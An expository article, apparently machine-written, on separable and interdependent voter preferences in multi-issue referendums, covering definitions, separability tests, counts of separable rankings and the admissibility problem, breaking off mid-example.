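# Separable and interdependent preferences when several issues are voted on at once

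## What separable and interdependent preferences are

When people vote on several questions at once, a voter's preferences are interdependent, or nonseparable, if what she wants on one question depends on how the others turn out. Otherwise, they are separable. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (Beveridge and Calaway, 2020) gives an example in which a city holds a referendum on two proposals, one to sponsor a new professional sports team and one to build a new stadium. One voter would most like to have both, then the team alone, then neither, and finally the stadium alone.

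Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, with the team first. Her ranking is

$$11 \succ 10 \succ 00 \succ 01.$$

She wants the team whether or not the city builds the stadium, since she prefers 11 to 01 with the stadium and 10 to 00 without it. She wants the stadium only if there is a team, since she prefers 11 to 10 with a team but 00 to 01 without one. This one-way dependence is enough to make her preferences interdependent.

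### Issues, bundles and majorities

An *issue* is one question that voters decide, here usually yes or no. A *bundle* is one complete set of decisions on all the issues, so the city ends up with one of the four bundles 11, 10, 01 and 00. In *issue-by-issue majority voting*, everyone votes on all the issues at the same time, and each issue passes or fails by its own majority. A *sincere ballot* copies the voter's favourite bundle, so the stadium voter's sincere ballot is yes on both issues.

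A set of issues is a *separable set* for a voter when she ranks its possible outcomes the same way whatever happens on the remaining issues. In symbols, let $x$ and $y$ be any two outcomes on the set, let $u$ and $v$ be any two outcomes on the rest, and read $\succeq$ as "at least as good as". The set is separable when

$$xu \succeq yu \iff xv \succeq yv.$$

In the example, the team passes this test and the stadium fails it. A voter is *issue-separable* if each single issue passes, and *fully separable* if every set of issues passes. The two conditions are equivalent when there are two issues, but with three or more a voter can be issue-separable without being fully separable.

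Three further terms describe a bundle's standing with the whole electorate. An example in *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, a textbook chapter on referendums, illustrates all three. A college has too few parking spaces, and its students can vote on whether to double the price of a parking permit (first issue) and whether to build a garage (second issue). Only three of them vote.

| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
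|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 10 | 01 | 11 | 00 |
| Mike | 01 | 11 | 10 | 00 |
| Pete | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |

The garage alone, 01, is the *Condorcet winner* because it beats every other bundle in head-to-head majority votes, two to one against 10 and 00 and three to none against 11. Doing nothing, 00, is the *Condorcet loser* because it loses two to one to each of the others. Bundle 11 is *Pareto-dominated*, since every voter prefers 01. If all three vote sincerely, only Dave votes for the price rise and only Mike votes for the garage. Both proposals then fail, so the college gets 00, the Condorcet loser. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, showed that when some voters have nonseparable preferences, majority rule can even pick a bundle that every other bundle Pareto-dominates.

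### Why voters mark issues and not bundles

Letting people vote directly on bundles would be the obvious remedy, but the number of bundles doubles with each additional yes-or-no issue, because every existing bundle can be extended with either a yes or a no. With $k$ issues there are $2^k$ bundles, so three issues make eight bundles and ten make 1,024. In November 1990 Californians faced 28 statewide propositions, which makes about 268 million bundles. Roughly 1.7 million people in Los Angeles County voted on at least one of the 28. Even if each of them had favoured a different bundle, more than 99 percent of the bundles would have received no vote.

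Ranking bundles is even harder than choosing one. In *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker thought that more than eight bundles would probably be too many for voters to rank, and three yes-or-no issues already produce eight. So officials ask a separate question on each of the $k$ issues and collect $k$ answers.

Voting issue by issue keeps the ballot much shorter but loses some information. Brams and colleagues proved that majority voting on each issue is equivalent to a points contest among bundles. Each ballot gives a bundle one point for every issue on which they agree and subtracts one for every issue on which they differ, and the bundle with the highest total wins. The stadium voter's yes-yes ballot therefore adds two points to 11, adds nothing to 10 or 01, and subtracts two from 00. This places a stadium without a team halfway between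 11 and 00, although she ranks it last.

She could avoid this if she knew the result on the team before she voted on the stadium. Brams and colleagues point out that legislators are often in that position, because they know whether an amendment has passed before they vote on the bill. Voters in a referendum fill in the whole ballot at once, so they have to guess the results on the other issues.

### Where interdependence comes from

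Two issues are *complements* if a voter values each one more when the other also passes. Beveridge and Calaway compare the stadium ranking to that of a shopper who prefers burgers and buns, then only burgers, then neither, then only buns. The shopper ranks buns alone last because they are no use without burgers.

Two issues are *substitutes* for a voter who values each one less when the other passes. In the parking vote, Dave sees the two proposals as remedies for the same shortage. He prefers either one to nothing, but once one has passed, he no longer wants the other.

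A shared budget can link measures that have nothing else in common. Brams and colleagues describe a voter who likes two bond issues about equally but fears for the state's credit rating if both pass. Her ranking might be 10 ≻ 01 ≻ 00 ≻ 11. The two bonds are substitutes for her, even though one might pay for schools and the other for sewers. Someone who scans a ballot for related subjects will miss this kind of interdependence. *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats, 2011) studies such voters.

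Sometimes a voter wants one measure only as a safeguard for another. In another example from Brams and colleagues, the first proposition lengthens prison sentences and the second builds new prisons. A voter who believes the jails are already overcrowded may support both and rank the bundles 11 ≻ 00 ≻ 01 ≻ 10. Longer sentences without new prisons are her worst outcome. She would also rather have neither measure than new prisons alone, so, unlike in the stadium case, her preference on each proposition depends on the outcome of the other.

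All of these links come from how a voter ranks the outcomes, and the wording of the proposals does not determine them. Pete votes on the same two parking proposals as Dave and opposes each one whether or not the other passes, so his preferences are separable. A planner who reads the ballot can suspect interdependence but cannot establish it without finding out what voters want.

### What interdependence is not

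Opinions on two issues can be correlated across an electorate even when no voter's opinion on either issue depends on the other's outcome. Such a correlation is easily mistaken for interdependence. Brams and colleagues looked at three environmental propositions on the 1990 Los Angeles ballots, concerning forests, water projects and parks. More than 34 percent of voters said yes to both water and parks, and more than 33 percent said no to both. They took this clustering as additional evidence that voters saw the measures as related. Voters may have seen them that way, but the clustering is poor evidence of interdependence. Someone who wants every environmental measure to pass, whatever happens to the others, has separable preferences, and so does someone who wants every one to fail. An electorate made up of these two types would produce a very strong correlation.

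Brams and colleagues guessed that preferences were only slightly interdependent among the 25.8 percent who voted yes on all three measures and the 25.3 percent who voted no on all three, partly because nearly all of them probably preferred a mixed result to the opposite of their own choice. They expected more interdependence among moderates. For example, a voter who wants exactly two of the three measures, and prefers forests and parks to water and parks, wants the water bonds only if the forest measure fails. They could only guess because a ballot records a voter's favourite combination but not how the voter ranks the others. With two issues, six rankings put yes on both (11) first. Two of them are separable and four are not, but all six produce the same sincere ballot.

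Interdependent preferences are different from logical links between propositions. Suppose a council votes on whether the old bridge is unsafe, whether the city must close every unsafe bridge, and whether it must close the old bridge. Anyone who says yes to the first two questions and no to the last has contradicted herself. This link follows from the meaning of the sentences, so it holds for every voter. A separate field, judgment aggregation, studies votes of this kind. Building a stadium without a team involves no contradiction. The voter in the example would hate that outcome, but her neighbour, who wants somewhere to hold concerts, might not.

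Finally, interdependent preferences are different from uncertainty about facts that other voters know. A voter who is unsure whether the ground at the site can carry a stadium may change her mind if she hears that the city's engineers are voting no, because their votes are evidence about the ground. Economists often call this case "interdependent" too. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, rule it out by assuming that voters have independent private values over bundles, so nothing that other people know would change what a bundle is worth to them. In their model, the best vote on one issue still depends on what happens to the others, because issues can be complements or substitutes. One way to tell the cases apart is to suppose the voter knows everything except the results. If she still cannot say whether she wants the stadium until she hears about the team, her preferences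 are interdependent in the sense used here.

### Where the idea came from

Separability began in economics, in the study of consumers and firms. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* traces its entry into consumer theory to a Japanese article by Masazo Sono in 1943 and to work by Wassily Leontief in 1947. Frondel and Schmidt write in *Separability* that the two arrived at it independently and that both wanted to deal with problems of aggregation, such as when an economist may treat many goods as one.

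A decade later, Robert Strotz and W. M. Gorman revived the idea to explain household budgets, according to *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation* (Blackorby, Primont and Russell, 1975). A household first divides its income among branches such as food and clothing, then decides how to spend each allotment without considering the other branches. Strotz and Gorman showed that certain separability conditions on the household's preferences justify this procedure. Issue-by-issue voting is a similar shortcut, in which an electorate settles each issue without considering the rest.

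The name "separability problem" comes from Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, who put it in the subtitle of *Voting on Referenda* in 1997. It means that voters may have interdependent preferences but cannot express them in a simultaneous vote. Their earlier text, *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, used the terms "dependent" and "independent" preferences, and "independent" there corresponds to issue-separable. Lacy and Niou were already circulating a paper on nonseparable preferences and referendums in 1994, which Brams and colleagues cited. *The Separability Problem in Referendum Elections*, the abstract of a later survey, is therefore a little late in dating the discovery to the late 1990s.

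### What someone planning such a vote has to find out

Whether to hold a vote issue by issue is one decision, but it rests on several smaller questions, which are best taken in this order:

1. How can one test whether a voter's ranking is separable, and which kind of separability does the purpose require?
2. How common are separable rankings likely to be?
3. How much interdependence is there in the electorate at hand, and what can a survey reveal about it?
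4. If preferences are separable, what does issue-by-issue majority voting guarantee?
5. Under which voting rules can people safely vote honestly?
6. Can the organisers actually carry out every bundle, and what changes if they cannot?
7. If preferences are interdependent and people vote sincerely anyway, how bad can the result be?
8. How should a voter mark her ballot when the right vote depends on other outcomes?
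9. How can organisers put linked issues on a ballot so that voters can express the link?
10. What do the answers imply for elections that fill several offices at once, and for public votes on how an AI system should behave?

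## How to test a voter's ranking for separability

With two issues, a voter's preferences are separable if the voter's preference on each issue stays the same under both outcomes of the other. With three or more, a voter can pass this test on every individual issue and still have interdependent preferences.

*Trouble in Direct Democracy* illustrates this with someone choosing a dessert. The issues are whether to include chocolate syrup, milk and ice cream, in that order, and her ranking is

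$$111 \succ 101 \succ 011 \succ 001 \succ 110 \succ 010 \succ 100 \succ 000.$$

The voter likes a chocolate milkshake of syrup, milk and ice cream best (111), then a sundae of syrup and ice cream (101). Another ingredient always improves the dessert for her, so each single issue is separable. Now suppose she can have only one of syrup and milk. With ice cream she takes the syrup, since she ranks 101 above 011. Without ice cream she takes the milk, since she prefers a glass of milk (010) to a glass of syrup (100). Because her ranking of the syrup-and-milk combinations depends on the ice cream, those two issues together are not a separable set, and her preferences are issue-separable but not fully separable.

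### Four conditions, from weakest to strongest

The weakest condition is issue-separability, under which whether a voter wants an issue to pass never depends on the rest.

*Quasi-separability*, as Ahn and Oliveros define it, extends this to groups of issues. Write each bundle as the set of issues that pass in it. A voter is quasi-separable if, for any two bundles $A$ and $B$,

$$A \succeq A \cap B \iff A \cup B \succeq B.$$

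Going from $A \cap B$ to $A$ adds the same issues as going from $B$ to $A \cup B$, namely those in $A$ but not in $B$. So if the voter would rather pass a whole group of issues than reject the whole group, she must prefer this whichever other issues pass. When the group has only one issue, this is issue-separability.

Full separability requires every group of issues to be a separable set. It also covers mixed outcomes, in which some of a group's issues pass and others fail.

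Finally, preferences are *additive* if each issue $i$ has a score $s_i$, possibly negative, such that

$$x \succ y \iff \sum_{i \text{ passes in } x} s_i > \sum_{i \text{ passes in } y} s_i.$$

Additive preferences are always fully separable. An issue on which two bundles agree adds the same amount to both totals, so it cannot affect which total is larger.

Each condition is strictly stronger than the one before. The dessert ranking is quasi-separable, because adding any group of ingredients is an improvement, but it is not fully separable. To get a ranking that is only issue-separable, change the second question to "Should we leave out the milk?", so that 1 now means no milk. The same tastes then give

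$$101 \succ 111 \succ 001 \succ 011 \succ 100 \succ 000 \succ 110 \succ 010.$$

Each issue is still separable. But with ice cream, she prefers yes on both of the first two questions to no on both ($111 \succ 001$), and without ice cream, she prefers no on both ($000 \succ 110$). A ranking needs at least five issues to be fully separable but not additive, and an example appears later.

Quasi-separability is awkward to test for because, unlike the other three conditions, it depends on which answer counts as "yes". The rewording changed that without changing what the voter wants. A ranking that stays quasi-separable under every possible rewording is fully separable, because for any two outcomes on a group of issues, some rewording makes the issues on which they differ all "yes" in one outcome and all "no" in the other. An organiser can skip quasi-separability and test for the conditions on either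 side of it.

### What different authors call "separable"

The word "separable" can mean more than one of these conditions. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, use it for single issues. So do Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, and Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005), in *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, which also defines additive preferences. Jonathan Hodge and his co-authors, whose work includes *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, require every set of issues to be separable.

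Probability theorists study the same rankings, with elementary events in place of issues, sets of events in place of bundles, and "more probable" in place of "better". Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, call a ranking "representable" if it comes from assigning a probability to each elementary event, which corresponds to giving each issue a score.

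| Term used here | Other names |
|---|---|
| Issue-separable | "separable" in Barberà and colleagues (1991), Barberà and colleagues (2005) and Lang and Xia; "monoseparable" in *Trouble in Direct Democracy* |
| Quasi-separable | the same in Ahn and Oliveros |
| Fully separable | "separable" or "completely separable" in *Trouble in Direct Democracy*; "completely separable" in Beveridge and Calaway; "de Finetti's axiom" in probability theory |
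| Additive | "additive" in Barberà and colleagues (2005); "representable" in Conder and Slinko |

Every additive ranking is separable in both senses of the word, so additivity is the stronger condition. Lang and Xia reverse this in a footnote, where they call separability "stronger than additivity" when each issue has finitely many options.

### Testing a complete ranking

Suppose an organiser has a voter's complete ranking, without ties. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* writes it as a matrix of zeros and ones, with one column for each issue and one row for each bundle, from best to worst. The quickest test compares each row with its mirror row, the one equally far from the other end. If the voter is fully separable, each row is the complement of its mirror row, with every 0 and 1 exchanged. The dessert ranking fails in two of its four pairs:

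| Row from the top | Its complement | Mirror row | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 000 | 000 | yes |
| 101 | 010 | 100 | no |
| 011 | 100 | 010 | no |
| 001 | 110 | 110 | yes |

The test works because taking the complement of every bundle reverses a separable ranking. Suppose $x \succ y$, and let $D$ be the set of issues on which the two bundles differ. On $D$, the complement of $x$ matches $y$ and the complement of $y$ matches $x$. Outside $D$, the bundles agree, so their complements also agree. If $D$ is separable, the change outside it doesn't affect the preference, so the complement of $y$ ranks above the complement of $x$. In a separable ranking this holds for every pair, so the best bundle's complement must come last, the second-best bundle's complement second to last, and so on.

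If the dessert voter preferred a glass of syrup to a glass of milk, the sixth and seventh rows would swap and every pair would match. Her ranking would then be additive, with scores of 4 for ice cream, 2 for syrup and 1 for milk.

A ranking that fails the mirror test is not fully separable. Passing proves less. A voter with the ranking

$$111 \succ 001 \succ 010 \succ 100 \succ 011 \succ 101 \succ 110 \succ 000$$

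passes, although she wants the first measure when both of the others pass ($111 \succ 011$) and opposes it when only the third does ($001 \succ 101$).

Next, the organiser tests each issue on its own by pairing the rows that differ only in that issue's column and checking which row in each pair ranks higher. To pass, the same answer, yes or no, must rank higher in every pair. With $k$ issues, each column has $2^{k-1}$ pairs, so each of the three ingredients has four.

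With three issues, a ranking that passes both the mirror test and the single-issue tests is fully separable. On any two of the issues, a voter with a fixed preference on each will always rank getting her way on both first and on neither last. The third issue could only affect which of the two she would rather give up, and the mirror test rules that out. With four or more issues, passing these tests is not enough, because the mirror test compares only opposite outcomes on the remaining issues, not outcomes that differ on just some of them.

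A complete test for any number of issues takes one comparison per issue. The organiser separates the rows with a 1 in a given column from the rows with a 0, deletes that column, and checks whether the two lists are in the same order. The dessert voter's order for syrup and milk is 11, 10, 01, 00 with ice cream and 11, 01, 10, 00 without it, so syrup and milk are not a separable set. Splitting the ranking by milk gives 11, 01, 10, 00 in both lists, and so does splitting it by syrup, so the other two pairs of ingredients are separable sets.

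If the lists match for every column, the voter is fully separable. Each comparison tests a set that leaves out just one issue, but smaller sets need no tests of their own, because the intersection of two separable sets is always separable. Beveridge and Calaway credit this result to Bradley, Hodge and Kilgour and give a short proof. Let $S$ and $T$ be separable, and let $x$ and $y$ be two outcomes on the issues they share. Write $a$ for the outcome on the issues only in $S$, $b$ for those only in $T$, and $c$ for those in neither. Then for any other outcomes $a'$, $b'$ and $c'$,

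$$
\begin{aligned}
x\,a\,b\,c \succeq y\,a\,b\,c &\iff x\,a\,b'c' \succeq y\,a\,b'c' && \text{because } S \text{ is separable}\\
&\iff x\,a'b'c' \succeq y\,a'b'c' && \text{because } T \text{ is separable.}
\end{aligned}
$$

The preference between $x$ and $y$ is therefore the same even after everything outside the shared issues has changed. Any smaller set is the intersection of sets that each leave out one issue, so only those larger sets have to be tested. This takes five comparisons for five issues, which form 30 sets, and ten comparisons for ten issues, which form 1,022.

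The union of two separable sets is not always separable. For the dessert voter, syrup and milk are each separable on their own, but the set containing both is not. Tests on small sets therefore cannot show whether larger sets are separable.

The intersection rule does not fully determine which patterns of separable sets are possible. With up to three issues, every pattern that satisfies the rule occurs in some ranking. With four issues, Beveridge and Calaway report a pattern that satisfies the rule but cannot occur in any voter's ranking. Its separable sets are {2}, {3}, {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}, plus the empty set and the full set. Hodge and TerHaar, who discovered this, concluded in *Classifying interdependence in multidimensional binary preferences* (2008) that the most natural attempts to characterise such patterns fail.

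### When the voter gives numbers

Sometimes an organiser knows roughly how much each bundle is worth to a voter as well as its rank. Write $u$ for these values. With two issues, the test is to compare

$$u(11) + u(00) \quad \text{with} \quad u(10) + u(01).$$

If the left side is larger, the issues are complements for her. If the right side is larger, they are substitutes, and if the sides are equal, her utility is additive. The left side minus the right side equals

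$$[u(11) - u(01)] - [u(10) - u(00)],$$

which is what the first issue is worth to her when the second passes, minus what it is worth when the second fails.

Ahn and Oliveros state the general version for any number of issues. A utility is *supermodular* if

$$u(A \cup B) + u(A \cap B) \geq u(A) + u(B)$$

for all bundles $A$ and $B$, *submodular* if the inequality always runs the other way, and additively separable if it is both. To check this, it is enough to run the two-issue test on every pair of issues, for each possible outcome on the rest. The result can be neither. A voter might see a stadium as a complement to a team and as a substitute for a concert hall.

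Two issues can be complements or substitutes for a voter whose preferences are still separable. Suppose a voter has $u(10) = 4$, $u(01) = 3$ and $u(00) = 0$. If $u(11) = 10$, the issues are complements for her, because $u(11)$ is greater than $u(10) + u(01) = 7$. If $u(11) = 6$, they are substitutes, and if $u(11) = 7$, her utility is additive. In all three cases her ranking is $11 \succ 10 \succ 01 \succ 00$, which is fully separable because she wants each issue to pass whatever happens on the other. Her preferences become interdependent only when the complementarity or substitution is strong enough to reverse what she wants on an issue.

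When that happens, we can tell the direction of the link from the ranking alone. The voter in the stadium example prefers 11 to 10 and 00 to 01, so $u(11) + u(00)$ must be larger than $u(10) + u(01)$ whatever the exact values, and the issues are complements. Dave, in the parking vote, prefers 10 to 11 and 01 to 00, so the issues must be substitutes for him. For a separable voter, the direction can depend on the exact values, which are much harder to learn than a ranking.

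Knowing whether a voter treats two issues as complements or substitutes can also make some comparisons unnecessary. If they are complements and she wants one even when the other fails, she will also want it when the other passes. If they are substitutes and she wants one even when the other passes, she will also want it when the other fails.

### Why full separability does not imply additivity

For up to four issues, a fully separable ranking without ties is always additive. In 1931 the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti asked, in effect, whether this is true for any number of issues. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that it is not true for five or more. Conder and Slinko reproduce four comparisons from the 1959 counterexample. One can build a ranking that contains all four by starting from scores that produce ties.

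Give issues 1 to 5 the scores 10, 9, 8, 5 and 4, and rank the bundles by their totals. Apart from ties that merely add the same issues to both sides, there are exactly four ties. Break each of them in favour of the bundle on the left:

| Preferred bundle | Less preferred bundle | Total of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2, 4 and 5 | 18 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 and 5 | 14 |
| 2 and 5 | 3 and 4 | 13 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 | 9 |

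Breaking a tie the same way when further issues are added to both bundles makes every comparison depend only on the issues on which the bundles differ, so the ranking is fully separable.

However, no set of scores can represent the ranking. Issues 1 and 3 appear once in each column, and issues 2, 4 and 5 appear twice in each, so the two columns must have the same total score. But the voter prefers the left bundle in every row, so the left bundle would need the higher score each time, which would make the left column's total higher.

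Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also proved that a fully separable ranking fails to be additive exactly when it contains this kind of conflict, a collection of comparisons in which each issue appears equally often on both sides. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) calls such a collection a "trading transform", because trading issues among the preferred bundles turns them into the less preferred ones. With five issues, four comparisons are always enough to show the conflict. Conder and Slinko constructed rankings for seven issues that require at least seven comparisons. A computer can avoid searching for such a collection by solving a system of linear inequalities for scores that satisfy all the comparisons.

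The gap comes from having only yes-or-no choices. Lang and Xia cite results of Debreu and Gorman showing that the two conditions essentially coincide when the issues are continuous quantities, such as budgets, and preferences are continuous too. The gap is unlikely to matter when testing real voters, since five issues make 32 bundles and Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker doubted that people could rank more than eight. It matters more in theoretical work, because a theorem about additive preferences may fail for voters whose preferences are fully separable but not additive.

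### Which condition a vote requires

If the ballot asks only for a yes or no on each issue, issue-separability is enough for the main guarantees. Ahn and Oliveros prove that a quasi-separable voter with one favourite bundle never gains, and sometimes loses, by casting an insincere ballot. Their proof changes one issue at a time, so it also works for voters who are only issue-separable. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* assumes full separability when it states that issue-by-issue majority voting elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, but Lang and Xia give the same guarantee for issue-separable voters. Issue-separability also suffices for the strategyproof rules that Barberà and colleagues (1991) identified, if every bundle is feasible. None of the four conditions, not even additivity, rules out a Pareto-dominated result.

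If a ballot asks people to rank combinations within a group of issues, the group itself must be a separable set. The dessert voter can say that she wants both syrup and milk without knowing about the ice cream, but she cannot rank all four combinations of the two without knowing that. *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability* (Le Breton and Sen, 1999) studies voters whose preferences are separable only between blocks of issues. If one voter treats the team and the stadium as one block and a new park as another, and her neighbour divides the same issues differently, it is hard to design one grouped ballot that suits them both.

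Additivity matters when some bundles are infeasible. Barberà and colleagues (2005) found that the set of strategyproof rules can then be substantially larger for additive voters than for voters who are only issue-separable. When every bundle is feasible, exactly the same rules are strategyproof for both kinds of voter.

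## How rare separable rankings are

The probability that a randomly drawn ranking passes the tests in the last section shows how strong an assumption it is to call voters' preferences separable. The counts below include only strict rankings, which have no ties.

### Two and three issues

Two issues make four bundles, which a voter can rank in $4! = 24$ ways. In a separable ranking, any of the four bundles can be the favourite, its complement must come last, and the other two can go in either order. Every ranking of this form is separable, so there are $4 \times 2 = 8$ of them, or one in three. Another eight rankings have exactly one separable issue, like the stadium voter's, and the remaining eight have none.

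With three issues, there are eight bundles and $8! = 40{,}320$ ways to rank them. Suppose an issue-separable voter's favourite is 111, where all three issues pass. The voter then wants each issue to pass whatever happens to the others. They therefore rank 000 last, and rank each bundle with two passing issues above the two bundles where only one of those issues passes. For example, they rank 110 above both 100 and 010.

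Each of 100, 010 and 001 must rank below two of 110, 101 and 011, so two of those larger bundles take second and third place. There are six ways to fill these places. Suppose 110 is second and 101 is third. If 011 comes next, the three single-issue bundles can follow in any order, which gives six rankings. If 100 comes next, 011 must follow it, and 010 and 001 can then go in either order, which gives two more. With 111 as the favourite, there are therefore $6 \times 8 = 48$ issue-separable rankings. Rewording the questions turns any favourite into 111, so the total is $8 \times 48 = 384$, or 1 in 105 of all possible rankings.

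Full separability allows fewer rankings because each must also pass the mirror test. Once 110 and 101 are in second and third place, their complements 001 and 010 must be seventh and sixth. Only 011 and 100 are left, and they can go in either order. That makes $6 \times 2 = 12$ rankings for each favourite and 96 in all, or 1 in 420. Gehrlein, Le Breton and Lepelley (2017) get the same number in *The Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner in the Logrolling Setting* by starting from the order of the three single-issue bundles, and they print all 96 rankings. The dessert ranking is among the other 288 issue-separable rankings.

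### Four issues and more

For larger numbers of issues, the counting takes a computer, but mathematicians have already done it for other purposes.

If a voter's favourite outcome is "yes on everything", their ranking is issue-separable when every bundle ranks above all the smaller bundles inside it. Mathematicians call such an order a linear extension of the Boolean lattice. The entry *Number of total orders extending inclusion on P({1,...,n})* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists 2 such orders for two issues, 48 for three, 1,680,384 for four and about $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ for five. Multiplying by the $2^k$ possible favourites for $k$ issues gives the total number of issue-separable rankings.

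Fully separable rankings correspond to the comparative probability orders of the last section. Fine and Gill (1976), in *The Enumeration of Comparative Probability Relations*, counted these by computer for up to six events, and Maclagan, in *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, extended the count to seven. Her table gives 1, 2, 14 and 546 for two to five issues. These counts hold fixed the voter's favourite and the order of the single-issue bundles, so the total number of separable rankings for $k$ issues is her number times $2^k \times k!$. For three issues this is $2 \times 8 \times 6 = 96$, as above.

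| Issues | All rankings | Issue-separable | Fully separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 8 (1 in 3) | 8 (1 in 3) |
| 3 | 40,320 | 384 (1 in 105) | 96 (1 in 420) |
| 4 | about $2.1 \times 10^{13}$ | 26,886,144 (1 in 778,000) | 5,376 (1 in 3.9 billion) |
| 5 | about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ | about $4.7 \times 10^{20}$ (1 in 555 trillion) | 2,096,640 (1 in $1.3 \times 10^{29}$) |

Additive rankings are rarer still from five issues on. Of the 546 orders that Maclagan counts for five issues, 516 are additive. The non-additive share rises from about 5 percent at five issues to 27 percent at six and 62 percent at seven. She leaves open whether the additive share eventually falls to zero. Fine and Gill showed that the number of additive orders for $k$ issues grows no faster than about $3^{k^2}$. For ten issues, $3^{100}$ has 48 digits, while the number of ways to rank the 1,024 bundles has 2,640.

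### Why the share falls to zero

A symmetry argument explains the collapse without any enumeration. Pick one issue and sort the bundles into pairs that differ only on that issue. With $k$ issues there are $2^{k-1}$ pairs. Exchanging the two bundles of one pair turns any ranking into another ranking and leaves the order within every other pair alone. If all rankings are equally likely, the order within each pair is therefore like an independent toss of a fair coin. The issue is separable only if every toss comes out the same way, which has probability

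$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{2^{k-1}} = 2^{\,1-2^{k-1}}.$$

The share of rankings in which the first issue is separable is 1/2 for two issues, 1/8 for three, 1/128 for four and 1/32,768 for five. A ranking is issue-separable only if its first issue is separable, so the share of issue-separable rankings falls to zero at least as fast.

Hodge and TerHaar proved the stronger result that, as the number of issues grows, the probability that a random ranking has no separable sets except the empty set and the set of all issues approaches 1. Those two sets are trivially separable in every ranking. A voter with no other separable sets is *completely nonseparable*. Her preferences on any question, or any group of questions short of the whole ballot, depend on the outcomes of other questions.

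The coin-tossing argument extends to this result. Take a set of $m$ issues. For each of the $2^{k-m}$ outcomes on the remaining issues, the ranking contains an order of the $2^m$ outcomes on the set, and by the same symmetry these orders are independent and uniformly random. The set is separable if all of them match the first, which has probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{(2^m)!}\right)^{2^{k-m}-1}.$$

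For a given $k$, the probability that a particular set of $m$ issues is separable is largest when $m = 1$, where it equals $2^{\,1-2^{k-1}}$. There are fewer than $2^k$ nontrivial sets, so the probability that any of them is separable is below $2^k \times 2^{\,1-2^{k-1}}$, which also goes to zero as $k$ grows.

The share of rankings that are completely nonseparable approaches its limit quickly as issues are added. With three issues, any given issue is separable on its own in 5,040 rankings, any given two are both separable on their own in 1,120, and all three are in 384. At least one issue is therefore separable on its own in $3 \times 5{,}040 - 3 \times 1{,}120 + 384 = 12{,}144$ rankings. Another 1,008 rankings have a separable pair of issues but no separable single issue. The remaining 27,168, or 67 percent, are completely nonseparable. Adding up the probabilities that each set of issues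 is separable shows that this share is above 96 percent for four issues and above 99.9 percent for five.

### Which patterns of separable sets are possible

A voter's ranking can fall between full separability and complete nonseparability, with some sets of issues separable and others not. Hodge and TerHaar posed the *admissibility problem* of determining which collections of sets can be exactly the separable sets of some ranking. The problem matters in practice because researchers who want to test voting methods on simulated electorates need voters whose preferences are interdependent to different degrees, but rankings drawn at random are almost all completely nonseparable.

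Any such collection must include the empty set and the set of all issues, and must satisfy the intersection rule proved in the last section. With three issues, there are six other sets of issues, so there are 64 possible collections. Of these, 45 satisfy the rule, and each of them occurs in some ranking.

With four issues, the only exception is the pattern mentioned in the last section, apart from renumbered versions of it. Its nontrivial separable sets are {2}, {3}, {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}. To see why no voter can have this pattern, suppose one does. We can word issues 2 and 3 so that she wants both to pass, and assume that if only one can pass, she prefers issue 2. (If she prefers issue 3, numbering the issues in reverse swaps the two and leaves the pattern unchanged.) Since {3,4} is separable and {4} is not, what she wants on issue 4 depends only on issue 3. We can word issue 4 so that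 she wants it to pass if issue 3 passes and fail otherwise. Her order for issues 3 and 4 is then 11, 10, 00, 01.

Among the outcomes on issues 2, 3 and 4, the worst in which issue 2 passes is 101, and the best in which it fails is 011. Issue 4 passes in both, so her preference between them depends only on issues 2 and 3, and she prefers 101. She therefore ranks every outcome in which issue 2 passes above every outcome in which it fails, and within each group she follows her order for issues 3 and 4. This ranking is the same whether issue 1 passes or fails, so {2,3,4} is also a separable set, which the pattern rules out.

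For five or more issues, nobody has published a complete list or a general test, and researchers have instead looked for ways to build rankings with particular patterns.

Hodge, Krines and Lahr developed *preseparable extensions*, which combine rankings of separate groups of issues. Every pattern this method produces includes a nontrivial set and its complement, such as {team, stadium} and {park}.

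Bjorkman, Gravelle and Hodge (2018), in *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem*, found a method that produces quite different patterns. In a *cubic* ranking, each bundle differs from the next on exactly one issue, as in the stadium voter's ranking, 11 ≻ 10 ≻ 00 ≻ 01. With three issues, the bundles correspond to the corners of a cube, and the ranking to a walk along its edges that visits each corner once.

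In a cubic ranking, the issue that changes between first and second place cannot belong to any nontrivial separable set. Suppose it did. A separable set has the same favourite outcome whatever happens on the other issues, so the set would have to be back at its favourite when an issue outside it first changed. Just before that change, the ranking would have to repeat its first bundle, which is impossible because each bundle appears only once. A set and its complement are therefore never both separable, since one of them contains the first issue to change. Bjorkman and colleagues prove more generally that the separable sets of a cubic ranking are nested, meaning that of any two, one contains the other.

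Even among cubic rankings, the share that is completely nonseparable rises quickly with the number of issues. None of the eight cubic rankings of two issues is completely nonseparable. With three issues, 48 of 144 are, and from the counts that Bjorkman and colleagues report, the share is 77 percent for four issues and 97 percent for five.

### Building a ranking with a chosen pattern

Beveridge and Calaway proved that a pattern is possible if any two of its sets are either nested or disjoint. They call these patterns *tree characters*, because one can draw the sets as a family tree, with each set below the smallest other set that contains it. Their method uses the *voter basis*. Each group of issues has a weight, and a bundle earns that weight in points only if an even number of the group's issues pass, counting zero as even. The bundles are then ranked by their total points.

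Suppose we want a voter on three issues whose only nontrivial separable sets are {1} and {2}. Give four groups the following points:

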